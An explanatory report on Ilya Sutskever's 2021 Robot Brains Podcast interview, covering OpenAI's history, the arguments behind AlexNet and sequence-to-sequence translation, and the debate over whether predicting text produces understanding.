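# Ilya Sutskever on The Robot Brains Podcast, August 2021

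## The episode, its speakers and OpenAI in August 2021

*Ilya Sutskever explains the origins of deep learning* (2021) is a 63-minute interview on The Robot Brains Podcast with Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of the AI company OpenAI. The host was Pieter Abbeel, a robotics professor who had once worked at OpenAI. The interview came out on 25 August 2021 as episode 22, the last of the show's first season. The episode's notes describe Sutskever's career but not the conversation, so this report has to take his opinions from his other talks and interviews. Their dates matter because some of his opinions have changed.

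The season had opened in March with Andrej Karpathy, who ran AI at Tesla. Judging by the guest list in My Podcast Data's *Explorez tous les épisodes de The Robot Brains Podcast*, close to half the people Abbeel talked to that year made or sold robots, such as hospital helpers, delivery drones, tomato pickers and rubbish sorters. He also invited a few researchers. Fei-Fei Li, who led the creation of the ImageNet photograph collection, appeared two weeks before Sutskever, who had become known through his work with that collection.

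### The two speakers

Sutskever was born in 1986 in the Soviet city of Gorky and moved to Israel at five and to Canada at sixteen. After about a month of Canadian high school, he entered the University of Toronto as a third-year undergraduate. He stayed for a doctorate under Geoffrey Hinton, who had kept working on neural networks while most of the field ignored them. In 2012 Sutskever, Hinton and Alex Krizhevsky built AlexNet, a network that recognises objects in photographs. Sutskever joined Google the next year when it bought Hinton's small company. There he helped devise sequence-to-sequence learning, which made neural networks good at translation. In a profile that AIPressRoom carried, his former colleague Jeff Dean recalled that he had "always been interested in language". Sutskever left Google at the end of 2015 to co-found OpenAI, where he remained until 2024.

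Introducing Sutskever on The Robot Brains Podcast, Abbeel counted four OpenAI systems among "his breakthroughs": GPT, which generates text; CLIP, which matches pictures with descriptions; DALL-E, which draws pictures from descriptions; and Codex, which writes computer code. This gives Sutskever somewhat too much credit, since large teams built all four. Wojciech Zaremba, another of OpenAI's founders and a close friend, gave a better idea of how Sutskever spent his days in *Wojciech Zaremba* (2021), episode 215 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, which appeared four days after Abbeel's interview. Zaremba said that Sutskever did not manage people and did not like to, and that he would cut himself off from the world for stretches to think, with an iPad.

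Zaremba also argued that his friend Sutskever's record could not be luck. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that if the chance of making one breakthrough is one in a million, the chance of making two is one in a million squared. This calculation assumes that the breakthroughs are independent, but they are not, because someone who has made one gets better colleagues and more computers for the next. Still, the milder point that very few people in the field had made more than one breakthrough seems fair.

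The Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Pieter Abbeel* describes Abbeel as a professor at Berkeley and director of its robot learning laboratory, working on imitation, in which a robot copies what a person shows it, and on learning by trial and error. He had worked at OpenAI alongside Peter Chen, a former doctoral student from his lab. In 2017 they co-founded Covariant, which builds learning software for industrial robots, with Chen as chief executive.

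Abbeel knew OpenAI's research from the inside, and he had since tied his own company to robotics, which OpenAI had dropped ten months before the interview. This made him a useful person to question Sutskever about the claim that neural networks improve with more data. Someone who owns robots has to worry about where that data will come from, because every example means moving a real arm. But Abbeel was not a sceptic. Both men had built their careers on deep learning, and the episode did not offer the case against it.

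### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers, called parameters, learned from data. The number of parameters is the usual measure of a network's size. Deep learning is the training of networks with many layers of units, each working on the output of the layer before. When an interviewer asked Sutskever to explain the technology simply, in Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI* (2023), he started with the brain, which he described as the best example of intelligence we have. He said it consists of a very large number of neurons whose operation is still mysterious. An artificial unit imitates a neuron only crudely. It multiplies each incoming number by a parameter, adds up the results and passes on the sum, usually after a small change such as replacing a negative sum with zero.

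Training is the process that finds good values for the parameters. A network so small that it hardly deserves the name is enough to show how. Suppose a single unit estimates how many minutes a walk will take, from the distance in kilometres and the climb in hundreds of metres. Its two parameters start at 10 and 5. For a walk of 3 kilometres with 200 metres of climbing, the estimate is 10 × 3 + 5 × 2 = 40 minutes. The walk actually took 50, so the estimate was 10 minutes short, and the training program now changes each parameter by this rule:

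new parameter = old parameter + 0.02 × error × input

The distance parameter goes up by 0.02 × 10 × 3 = 0.6, to 10.6, and the climb parameter by 0.02 × 10 × 2 = 0.4, to 5.4. For the same walk the unit now gives 42.6 minutes, which is still wrong but closer. The distance parameter moved further because its input was larger, so it had more effect on the answer. The programmer picks the step size, 0.02. It is small because the next walk may move the parameters the other way, and the aim is a pair of values that works tolerably well on thousands of walks, including new ones.

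In a deep network, most parameters sit several layers away from the final answer. Backpropagation works backwards through the layers to find how much each parameter contributed to the error, and each is then adjusted slightly to reduce it. Repeating these adjustments, a few examples at a time, is called stochastic gradient descent. Zaremba thought he could derive it on paper for a high-school student. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast he was still amazed that it works at all, and that the same simple recipe, run on thousands of machines, produces behaviour that people call human-like.

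Thousands of machines provide a great deal of compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. Zaremba described compute, data and algorithms as three levers whose effects multiply. He said OpenAI staff had tried to measure how much each had contributed and found that more of the gains so far came from compute than from better algorithms. He gave no figures, and he noted that spending on compute cannot keep growing exponentially, because eventually nobody could afford it.

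The walking example is a case of supervised learning, which means training on examples that come with the right answer. Often there is no right answer to give, as in a long game where nobody can label each move as correct or incorrect, though everyone can see who won. Reinforcement learning handles such cases by trial and error. The program acts, and training makes the actions that lead to a reward more likely. A reward at the end of a game gives little information about which of several thousand moves earned it, so the method usually needs an enormous number of attempts.

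### OpenAI's first six years

OpenAI began in late 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. According to AIPressRoom, it had $1 billion in backing from Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and others. From the start it aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most intellectual work that people can do. Few people took that prospect seriously at the time.

Large networks are expensive to train, and in March 2019 OpenAI changed its structure so that it could raise more money. It set up a company, controlled by the nonprofit, that could take in investors but capped what they could earn. Microsoft became a partner that July, investing $1 billion. When Abbeel interviewed him, Sutskever was chief scientist of an organization that was part charity and part business.

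In those years OpenAI became known mostly for its research on games, robot hands and language. It trained a system to play Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five fight over a map, using reinforcement learning by self-play. In self-play, a network plays against copies of itself and is rewarded for winning. Its opponent improves as it does, so it always faces a player of about its own strength. The method needs no expert games to copy, and only compute limits the amount of practice. In April 2019 the system beat the reigning world champions. Zaremba later said the trained players collaborated and seemed to have some expectation of whether they would win a fight, though he acknowledged that he might be anthropomorphising.

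He took Dota 2 and AlphaGo as evidence that reinforcement learning could solve hard problems. AlphaGo, a program from the Google-owned lab DeepMind, had beaten the best human players of the board game Go. He led the team that tried to find out whether reinforcement learning could also train a machine to do arbitrary tasks in the physical world.

He explained on the Lex Fridman Podcast that most robots have hardware suited to one job. A robot that opens bottles probably has a bottle opener at the end of its arm, which makes the task easier but the robot useless for anything else. His team chose a hand with five fingers because human hands can manage a wide range of objects. They had it solve a Rubik's Cube because they saw no way to program the finger movements manually. Working out which faces to turn was easy compared with turning them without dropping the cube.

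Reinforcement learning needs far more attempts than a physical hand can make, so the team trained the network in simulation, where attempts require only compute. But no simulator gets friction and weight exactly right, and a network that has mastered one slightly wrong simulation may fail in the real world. The team therefore repeatedly picked the cube's friction, weight and other such quantities at random, and the network practised for the equivalent of thousands of years. The network also had a memory, so if one face of the cube was stiff, it could detect this after the first push and then press harder. Zaremba compared this to lifting a glass straight after a bench press, when the arm has got used to another weight and takes a second to adjust. The network learned to handle all the simulated cubes, and it could then handle the real one too.

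### Why the robotics team closed

OpenAI's robot hand solved a Rubik's Cube in 2019. According to *Bye Bye Bots*, OpenAI quietly shut the robotics programme in October 2020, and the news got out only the following summer. Zaremba had mentioned it in *Wojciech Zaremba — What Could Make AI Conscious?* (2021), an episode of Gradient Dissent, a podcast from a company that makes tools for AI developers. VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team* quoted his explanation that "we can make a gigantic progress whenever we have access to data". He said robotics lacked the rich data available in other fields, and called the decision quite hard.

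Zaremba did not discuss the closure with Fridman, but he did describe the shortage of data. People who write text or code leave a record of the work as they do it, and a huge amount of it exists. The equivalent for robotics would be gigabytes recorded from the robot's own point of view as it solved many kinds of problems, and hardly any of that existed. With such data, he thought, progress would be very easy.

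The other troubles he listed had more to do with machinery. Robots need maintenance, and you can't copy them a million times or replay an experiment exactly. At one point a colleague's network was solving the cube more reliably than anybody else's, and no one knew why until they found that he was running it from a laptop with a faster processor. The network was the same, but its commands reached the hand sooner. Delay also limited the size of the network. Zaremba wanted enormous networks that could take five minutes to answer if the answer was worth it, but the hand had to react before the cube slipped out.

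It is not clear how much weight to give the data explanation. Zaremba, who had run the team, gave it after the decision, and more data would not have prevented the breakages and delays. But it fits the work OpenAI gave him next. By August 2021 he was managing the language and code teams.

Asked how he would build a robotics company now, Sutskever said he would first find a task that customers would pay for, then spend about $10 million recording people as they steered a robot through it, and train a network on the recordings. This is supervised learning, a marked change from his team's strong early belief in reinforcement learning. In the longer run, he hoped models that understood video as well as GPT understood text would give a robot some common sense before it had touched anything.

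Something close to that has since happened. In Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI, recalled teaching a robot to play checkers in 2016, which was great fun but far from a product. He contrasted it with newer companies that get robots folding laundry within months. He thought this was possible because a robot can now take instructions in ordinary language and use a vision system that somebody else has already trained.

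## The case for large neural networks: AlexNet and machine translation

Sutskever dates his confidence in large neural networks to 2010 or 2011. He explained his reasoning in *Ilya Sutskever*, a May 2020 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast. Neurons are slow, each firing perhaps ten times in a tenth of a second, yet a person can recognise an object in that time. So the brain must do it in about ten steps, with many neurons working in parallel at each step. A ten-layer network also works in ten steps, so a large enough one should be able to recognise objects too.

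The argument so far is only that some setting of the parameters would do the job. Training still has to find that setting, and the network has to work on photographs it has never seen. For training, Sutskever relied on the work of his Toronto colleague James Martens, who in 2010 trained networks of roughly that depth. For new photographs, he relied on a theory about overfitting, where a network memorises its training examples and does badly on others. According to the theory, a network trained on more examples than it has parameters will not overfit. He concluded that a very big network trained on lots of labelled data "must succeed".

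He was slightly more careful in *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries* (Beyer, 2015), an interview for the technology publisher O'Reilly, where he said "almost necessarily succeed". He had seen the point about slow neurons in a paper from the early 1980s and didn't claim it as his own.

*Overview*, a set of lecture slides that Guerzhoy (2016) adapted from Sutskever's, explains the appeal of deep networks. A Python program can compute almost anything, but no learning algorithm of the time could write one from examples. Logistic regression, which amounts to a single artificial unit, is easy to train but can't do much. Deep networks were powerful and could also be learned from examples.

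### The comparison with the brain

Laboratories can measure how fast neurons fire and how fast recognition happens, but equating one firing with one layer is a guess. A real neuron may do much more between two firings than an artificial unit does, in which case it would take many more than ten layers to match ten firings. Sutskever told Fridman that he had thought real and artificial neurons were probably not so different if you squinted, and had decided to assume so and carry on.

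The idea that ten layers are enough has not held up very well. Sutskever told O'Reilly in 2015 that the best vision networks got deeper every year and by then had 25 layers or more. This supports his view that depth matters, as he said, but if ten layers had been enough, adding fifteen more should not have helped so much.

The comparison also leaves out how the brain acquired this ability. Someone who recognises a cup in a tenth of a second has a brain shaped by evolution and by years of looking at cups. The tenth of a second is only the time the finished network takes to run.

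### Training a deep network

Most researchers in the 2000s thought gradient descent could not train a network with many layers, because it seemed to stop improving the network long before it was any good. The usual remedy, which Hinton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov published in 2006, was to train the layers one at a time and then adjust them all together.

Martens (2010), in *Deep learning via Hessian-free optimization*, argued that gradient descent had not actually stopped. If the error is the height of a landscape and the parameters are the position on the map, training moves downhill, and in a deep network the route often follows a long, narrow valley. Gradient descent takes its longest steps where the ground is steepest, so it bounces from wall to wall. Shorter steps prevent the bouncing, but then it barely moves along the valley floor, which slopes only slightly.

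Martens's method also uses the curvature, how fast the slope changes, and takes a step in each direction equal to the slope divided by the curvature. Suppose the slope is 10 and the curvature 100 across the valley, while the slope is 0.1 and the curvature 0.001 along the floor. Gradient descent moves a hundred times further across the valley than along it. Martens's method moves 0.1 across and 100 along. A full table of curvatures would need a row and a column for every parameter, which is far too much to compute, so he used a technique that needs only the change in slope along one direction at a time.

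He tried it on autoencoders, networks that compress a picture through a narrow middle layer and then reconstruct it. For handwritten digits, the network compressed 784 pixel values into a layer of 30 units. On new pictures of simple curves, his networks, which started from random parameters, had an error of 0.20, compared with 0.82 for the layer-by-layer method. On new pictures of digits and faces, the two methods had about the same error after he added some protection against overfitting.

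Sutskever's reaction was "this is it". Martens had removed the main reason for thinking that deep networks were hopeless, but Sutskever's conclusion went well beyond the evidence. The experiments reconstructed small greyscale pictures without using labels, and did not test whether a network could recognise objects in photographs.

Sutskever, Martens and colleagues (2013) soon showed, in *On the importance of initialization and momentum in deep learning*, that the elaborate method was hardly necessary. Ordinary gradient descent nearly matched it when used with momentum and carefully chosen random starting values. Momentum adds part of the previous step to each new one, so repeated small steps in the same direction grow larger. On the curves, momentum cut the error on the training pictures from 0.48 to 0.074, while the best version of Martens's method reached 0.058. Sutskever and his colleagues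 concluded that earlier attempts had probably failed because of bad starting values.

Sutskever explained why those values matter in an interview on the podcast Talking Machines, transcribed in Interconnects' *Ilya on deep learning in 2015*. Each layer multiplies the signal by its parameters. If every layer halves the signal, only about a thousandth is left after ten layers, and changing the input hardly changes the output. Gradient descent then fails, because it can only strengthen an existing connection between input and output. If every layer doubles the signal, the signal grows about a thousandfold and learning becomes unstable. Researchers had usually started with values that were too small.

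Sutskever said there were "no mathematical guarantees whatsoever" that training would succeed. A theorist would have no reason to expect success, but training did succeed, and he called that an empirical fact. The claim "must succeed" therefore rested on experience, which was limited in 2011.

### AlexNet

The experience came in 2012 with AlexNet, a network that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* and entered in an annual contest for recognising objects. When a computing journal reprinted the paper in 2017, the three added a prologue recalling that most vision researchers had believed people had to design a vision system by hand, from a detailed understanding of the task. A leading conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks for images, on the grounds that such networks gave no insight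 into how to design a vision system.

Sutskever told the Lex Fridman Podcast that the doubters' view was "pretty rational", since neural networks were not the best method for almost anything. There was also no test hard enough to settle the argument until the ImageNet contest, which had 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. A program could offer five labels for each new photograph, and its top-5 error was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong.

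AlexNet had eight layers, 650,000 units and 60 million parameters. Sutskever had worried mainly about whether anyone had enough compute to train something that large. Krizhevsky solved this by writing very fast code for graphics chips, which can do many simple calculations at once. The network was too big for the memory of one graphics card, so they split it across two and trained it for five to six days.

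Their entry had a top-5 error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. It averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which had also trained on a larger collection of 15 million photographs. A single network trained only on the contest's photographs got 18.2%, still eight points better than the runner-up, which averaged several programs. Depth also mattered, since removing any one of the middle layers raised the error on the stricter one-guess measure by about two percentage points, although each layer held no more than 1% of the parameters.

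The result strongly supported the argument's conclusion but counted against one of its premises. AlexNet had fifty times more parameters than training photographs. A label that picks one of 1,000 categories carries about 10 bits of information, and Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that this was not enough to learn so many parameters without considerable overfitting. To reduce overfitting, they cut shifted and mirrored patches out of each photograph, which multiplied the training set by 2,048, though the copies were very similar. They also switched off a random half of the units in two of the layers at each training step, so that no unit could rely too heavily on another.

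AlexNet's designers also relied on built-in knowledge, because, they wrote, even ImageNet was too small to specify the whole problem of recognising objects. They used a convolutional network, in which a small detector, 11 by 11 pixels in the first layer, slides over the whole picture using the same parameters everywhere. A detector that has learned to find an edge in one corner can then find it anywhere else, and the network needs far fewer parameters. This design builds in the assumptions that neighbouring pixels belong together and that a pattern can appear anywhere. The doubters were therefore right that some design was necessary, but it took much less than they had thought.

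By 2020 Sutskever was calling the theory about data and parameters "very incomplete", because networks with more parameters than data often still generalise well. His original argument had not covered such networks, including AlexNet.

### Translating with two networks

At Google, Sutskever took the same approach to translation. AlexNet always took in a picture of the same size and put out 1,000 numbers, but sentences vary in length, and a translation may differ from the original in word count and word order. This difference was awkward to handle, though Sutskever said on Talking Machines that it was mainly a technicality.

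Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, used two recurrent networks to translate English into French. A recurrent network takes in one word at a time and updates its memory, a list of numbers, after each word. Both networks were LSTMs, a type that is good at retaining information over many steps. The first read the English sentence to the end, when its memory held 8,000 numbers representing the whole sentence. The second started from those numbers and wrote the French.

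It did so by assigning a probability to every French word in its vocabulary, given the 8,000 numbers and the words so far:

probability of a translation = product of the probabilities of its words, each given the English sentence and the French words before it

Suppose the English is "the cat sleeps". If the network gives "le" a probability of 0.5, then "chat" 0.4, then "dort" 0.6 and then the end of the sentence 0.9, the translation "le chat dort" has a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.108. To choose a translation, the program kept a handful of partial translations, extended each by every possible word and discarded all but the most likely.

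Training on 12 million pairs of sentences raised the probability of the correct translation. As *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) explains, the error passes back from the second network into the first, so the two learn together. The first network learned to put into the 8,000 numbers whatever helped the second to translate, so nobody had to decide what the numbers should mean.

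The older method, phrase-based translation, collects translations of short phrases from existing texts and joins them. The table gives the results in BLEU, a score out of 100 for how closely a translation matches a human translation.

| System | BLEU score |
|---|---|
| One pair of networks, English in normal order | 26.17 |
| One pair of networks, English reversed | 30.59 |
| Phrase-based system | 33.30 |
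| Five pairs of networks, English reversed | 34.81 |
| Phrase-based system, with the networks helping to choose among its 1,000 best candidates | 36.5 |
| Best system at the time | 37.0 |

The networks beat the phrase-based system only when five pairs were combined, and they did not beat the best system. *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* overstates their performance when it says they matched the best results of other methods. Still, they had a limited vocabulary and almost no built-in knowledge of language, while specialists had refined the phrase-based method for years.

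The improvement from reversing the English is odd because the average distance between a word and its translation stays the same. If the English words are a, b, c and their translations are A, B, C, the normal order is a b c A B C, and each word is three places from its translation. The reversed order is c b a A B C, and the distances are one, three and five, which still average three, but "a" is now next to "A". Sutskever and colleagues thought that this close pair helped training get started, though they said they had no complete explanation. They had expected the reversal to help with the beginning of a translation and harm the end, and were surprised when it helped with long sentences too.

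The design had an obvious weakness, which was that it squeezed every sentence, however long, into 8,000 numbers. An alternative called attention lets the second network use the original words directly and give most weight to the relevant ones. In 2015 Sutskever told O'Reilly that models with attention "simply work better". By 2020 the transformer, a design built around attention, had replaced recurrent networks in most work on language, though he thought recurrent networks might one day come back.

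### Whether the argument proves too much

Sutskever and colleagues made the boldest version of the argument for large networks in the introduction to their translation paper. They wrote that if a large network has a parameter setting that does a task well, for example because people can do the task very quickly, backpropagation "will find these parameters and solve the problem". Their only condition was that the labelled examples contain enough information to determine the parameters.

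This can't be literally true. A counterexample is a lamp with 100 switches that lights when an odd number of a secret 50 are on. A small network with the right parameters could predict the lamp perfectly, and a few hundred examples would be enough to identify the secret switches. But a guess that gets 49 of the 50 right predicts the lamp no better than a coin toss. Gradient descent works by small improvements, and in this case no partial answer improves the predictions.

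Their own experiment also suggests that how much training finds depends on how people present the problem. Reversing the English added no parameters and no information, yet it raised the score by more than four points, about three times their network's margin over the phrase-based system. The field's history is also a problem for the argument. Researchers in the 1980s had backpropagation, and neurons were just as slow then. Their lack of data and compute is consistent with the argument, but they also lacked good starting values, which are not part of it.

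The best reply is to narrow the claim. Sutskever told O'Reilly that he was talking about "naturally occurring" problems, and nobody can solve the lamp puzzle at a glance. If people do something quickly and well, they must have acquired the skill through evolution or practice, probably in stages where being partly right was already useful. Gradient descent should also find small improvements to make on those tasks. This makes success likely but not guaranteed, which was reason enough to try in 2012, when a test took two graphics cards and a week. Few people thought it was worth trying. Sutskever told Fridman that all the ideas were already there, and that the field had lacked data, compute and conviction.

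## Whether predicting text produces understanding

AlexNet learned from photographs that people had labelled, and the translation networks from sentences that people had translated. Ordinary text needs no such preparation, because each prediction can be checked against the word that actually comes next. A language model is a network trained to assign probabilities to the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Sutskever said in a March 2023 talk with Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that the hard part had been realising that next-word prediction was worth training for (*OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, 2023).

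Sutskever thought predicting text was worthwhile because good prediction takes understanding. He explained this with a mystery novel in Scale AI's *What's Next for AI Systems & Language Models* (2021), an interview posted six weeks after Abbeel's, and used the same example in 2022 and 2023. On the last page, the detective is about to name the culprit, so the next word is the name. A careful reader can narrow it down to two or three people, while someone who knows only how English sentences usually go has no idea which character it is.

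### How prediction is scored

Training scores each prediction by its loss:

loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the true word)

The loss is 0.69 when the model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.5, 0.11 when the probability is 0.9, and 4.6 when it is 0.01. Training lowers the average loss over a large amount of text.

Suppose the novel has six suspects. A model that has learned only that a suspect's name comes next gives each a probability of one sixth, for a loss of 1.79. A model that follows the plot does better. Its loss is 0.69 if it can narrow the choice to two suspects, and 0.11 if it is 90% sure of the right one.

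In an 80,000-word novel, though, cutting the loss on one name from 1.79 to 0.11 lowers the average loss by only about 0.00002. A model could gain as much by predicting commas very slightly better. This fits the order of learning Sutskever described on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2020. A language model first picks up surface patterns such as spaces and capital letters, then common words, spelling and syntax. Meaning and facts come last, and only in larger models, which have little left to gain from syntax.

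The loss also measures compression, since a program that predicts a text well can store it in less space. Sutskever told Huang that to compress data really well, you must extract "all the hidden secrets" in it. He explained the theorem behind this to Fridman. The shortest program that outputs your data would also give the best possible predictions, but no amount of compute is guaranteed to find it. He called neural networks "the next best thing". The theorem therefore doesn't show how many of the secrets a real network has found.

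### The argument at its strongest

Sutskever called text "a projection of the world" because people write about the world they live in. Counting which words tend to go together will predict stock phrases, but it fails when the right continuation depends on what has happened or what somebody wants. He told Huang that to keep improving, a network has to learn "some representation of the process that produced the text". That year he also told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that prediction is statistics, but that to compress the statistics you need to understand what about the world creates them.

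His best illustration was colour. A network trained only on text has had no visual input, yet it can correctly output that red is more like orange than like blue. A person hears perhaps a billion words in a lifetime, too few to learn much about colour without sight, but a model can train on trillions, and visual information "slowly leaks in through text".

Patel asked whether a model that learns to imitate people could surpass them. Sutskever thought it could, because you could ask it what a person of great insight would do, even if no such person exists. This is much more speculative than the colour example, because no text shows whether the model has guessed correctly about an imaginary genius, whereas plenty of text shows how people describe red and orange.

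The weak point in the main argument is the claim that a model "must" understand text to predict it well. A model could name the murderer by picking the least suspicious character, as experienced readers do, or because a review in its training data gave away the ending. Understanding would help with prediction, but it is necessary only when no shortcut works. Sutskever himself told Fridman that a network solves a problem "in the easiest way possible", and that it won't learn to reason from a task that doesn't require reasoning.

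In Clearer Thinking's *What, if anything, do AIs understand?* (2022), Sutskever called understanding "a bit of a nebulous concept" and said that an advantage of next-word accuracy was that it was easy to measure. He doubted that simply scaling up GPT would produce a model that could beat the world chess champion, unless someone happened to have uploaded a lot of excellent chess data.

### The sentiment neuron

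The first good evidence for the argument came from Amazon reviews. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units to predict the next character in 82 million reviews, without labels showing which were favourable. Training took a month on four graphics chips.

They then trained a simple classifier on labelled sentences from film reviews, using the network's units as its input. It classified 91.8% of new sentences correctly, against 90.2% for the previous best system, a combination of 30 models. A few hundred labelled examples were enough to beat every earlier result.

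One unit held most of the information. On a separate set of film reviews, that unit alone distinguished favourable from unfavourable reviews with 92.3% accuracy, compared with 92.9% for all 4,096 units together. The researchers then held the unit at a fixed value while the network generated text. At the positive setting, it produced sentences like "Best hammock ever!", and at the negative setting, "A waste of time and money." This is stronger evidence than a correlation because it shows that the unit affected which words the network produced.

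Sutskever said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that a smaller network, with 500 units, had no such neuron. He suggested that the larger one had run out of syntax to learn, so sentiment was the next thing that would improve its predictions. In the paper, Radford and colleagues were more cautious and called it an open question why the network represented sentiment so neatly.

It is less clear how much understanding this took. An older method that only counts short runs of words scored 91.9% on the same film reviews, so word choice alone reveals much of the sentiment. The researchers had also chosen training text that resembled the test. The network had learned the kind of meaning that helps predict reviews, and it did poorly on sentences from picture captions, such as one about a sea turtle hunting for fish.

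### From GPT to GPT-3

The next step was to train on more varied text. Sutskever called the sentiment neuron the precursor to GPT, which used the newer transformer design. GPT had about 100 million parameters in 2018, GPT-2 had 1.5 billion in 2019, and GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020.

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested GPT-3 without further training. In the few-shot tests, they gave the model some solved examples of a task followed by an unsolved one, and let it continue the text.

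One of these tests, LAMBADA, is close to a small version of the mystery novel. The model has to supply the last word of a passage, and the final sentence alone is not enough to guess it. The best earlier system got 68.0% right, while GPT-3 got 76.2% with no examples and 86.4% with several. The examples helped partly by making the format clear, since the answer had to be a single word that ended the sentence. The smallest model in the series did worse with examples, so the ability to use them came with size. Many of the passages were also in GPT-3's training data, though Brown and colleagues estimated that this hardly affected the score.

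GPT-3 did less well at choosing the right ending for a story or a set of instructions, scoring 79.3% compared with 95.6% for people. The test consists of questions selected to be hard for language models and easy for humans. GPT-3 also struggled to judge whether one sentence follows from another. These results are what you would expect from a model that had learned a fair amount about meaning but still relied heavily on shortcuts.

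### Pictures and code

In 2021 OpenAI applied the idea to other kinds of data. Sutskever told Scale AI that CLIP and DALL-E were "the same old recipe", a familiar network trained on a big collection of captioned pictures.

DALL-E follows the recipe closely. Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation*, first compressed each picture into a grid of 1,024 tokens, each one of 8,192 kinds. A transformer with 12 billion parameters then learned from 250 million pairs of captions and pictures to predict each pair as a single stream of tokens. It could draw a tapir made of accordion, which presumably appeared in none of its training photographs. In a comparison with an earlier system, people found DALL-E's pictures more realistic 90% of the time, though each was the one CLIP ranked highest out of 512 attempts.

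CLIP is a partial exception. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) first trained a network to predict the exact words of each picture's caption. It learned slowly because the text people write alongside pictures varies so much. Predicting the words in any order was three times as efficient, and predicting only which caption belonged to which picture improved efficiency another fourfold. After training on 400 million pairs, CLIP matched a well-known vision network on ImageNet without using any of ImageNet's training photographs. Prediction therefore taught the network to recognise objects, but predicting every detail of the captions was inefficient.

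Codex is a GPT model trained further on computer code. Code makes a good test because you can run it to see whether it works. For *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), Chen, Tworek and colleagues wrote 164 new programming problems, since answers to existing ones were already online. Codex solved 28.8% at the first attempt and GPT-3 solved none. With 100 attempts per problem, Codex produced at least one working solution for 70.2%.

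Codex did much worse on tasks with more steps. It nearly always succeeded in adding one to every number in a list, but only about one time in six in summing the odd numbers in even positions. Chen and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that starting from a GPT-3 model already trained on ordinary text made training faster but did not improve the final result. They thought the amount of code might have been large enough to make the earlier training unnecessary.

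### The critics

Five months before Abbeel's interview, the linguist Emily Bender, the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru and two colleagues published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). Much of it is about the cost of large models and the prejudices in text from the web. They also argued that text is only the form of language, that meaning links this form to something outside it, such as what a speaker intends, and that a model trained on form alone never learns that link. In their view, the model strings words together based on how they have been combined before, "without any reference to meaning". Its output seems meaningful because readers are used to words coming from a mind and supply the meaning themselves.

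Bender and Alexander Koller had illustrated the point in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) by imagining a clever octopus that taps an underwater cable between two islands. It listens to two people chatting until it can pass for one of them. Then the other is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus has never come across a bear or a stick, so it can't give a useful answer.

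But the octopus has heard only two people's small talk, while a language model's training text includes a good deal about bears. Sutskever's colour example also suggests that text conveys the relations between things. Bender could reply that no number of relations between words connects any of them to an actual colour. The disagreement is then about what "meaning" requires, and better predictions won't settle it. The objection applies less directly to CLIP and DALL-E, which were also trained on pictures. Sutskever partly agreed in 2021, when he told Scale AI that models trained only on text might be missing something, because people also see and walk around.

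In a 2020 article for MIT Technology Review, the psychologist Gary Marcus and his coauthor Ernest Davis used GPT-3's mistakes to argue that it had learned how words relate to other words and very little about the world. In one example, they gave it a story in which you pour some grape juice into your cranberry juice, can't smell it because you have a cold, and drink it because you are thirsty. GPT-3 continued the story by writing that you were now dead. Marcus has long argued that neural networks need to be combined with explicit symbols and rules.

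The cranberry story is weaker evidence than it looks. GPT-3's task was to continue the text plausibly, and a story that dwells on a drink you can't smell sounds like the start of a poisoning. Sutskever told Huang that such a model predicts how a random piece of internet text would continue, and that making it truthful takes further training. But in the same talk he called unreliability the biggest obstacle to making the models useful.

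Sutskever told Clearer Thinking that GPT-3 got much better at mathematics when asked to write out its steps, and that the human brain is a neural network that can reason with symbols. The GPT-3 result is relevant evidence on whether predicting text can produce symbolic reasoning. The brain example shows only that some neural network can reason this way, and leaves open whether one can learn to by predicting text.

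### What a model can do and what it represents

The two sides were often answering different questions. Marcus's juice example, LAMBADA and the Codex problems test what a model can do, while the sentiment neuron concerns what a model represents internally. A model can fail a test despite representing the subject well, and it can pass by using a shortcut.

Sutskever told Fridman in 2020 that he would be impressed if an AI system wrote really good code or proved hard theorems, and that it would be hard to deny that a system reasons if it proved something new. By 2026 AI models had done both. Their success rebuts the claim that such systems could never do work that requires reasoning, although these models had a lot of training beyond predicting text.

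Researchers now have better tools for the second question than they had in 2017. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found that activity representing Texas, a word not in the question, led to the answer, Austin. When they replaced it with the activity for California, the model answered Sacramento. The model had combined two facts rather than simply memorising the answer. But their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and Bender could still ask what connects the activity for Texas to the actual place.

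Keyon Vafa and colleagues got a less encouraging result in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a transformer to predict the paths of planets in simulated solar systems, and it did so very well. Every path followed Newton's law of gravity, so by Sutskever's argument the network should have learned something like that law. But when they trained it a little further to predict the forces on the planets, its answers implied a nonsensical law, which changed with the sample of solar systems. The network had apparently found an easier way to predict orbits. It is not known how often large language models do the same, or whether more varied data would prevent this.

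## Whether scale leads to AGI, and how to make it safe

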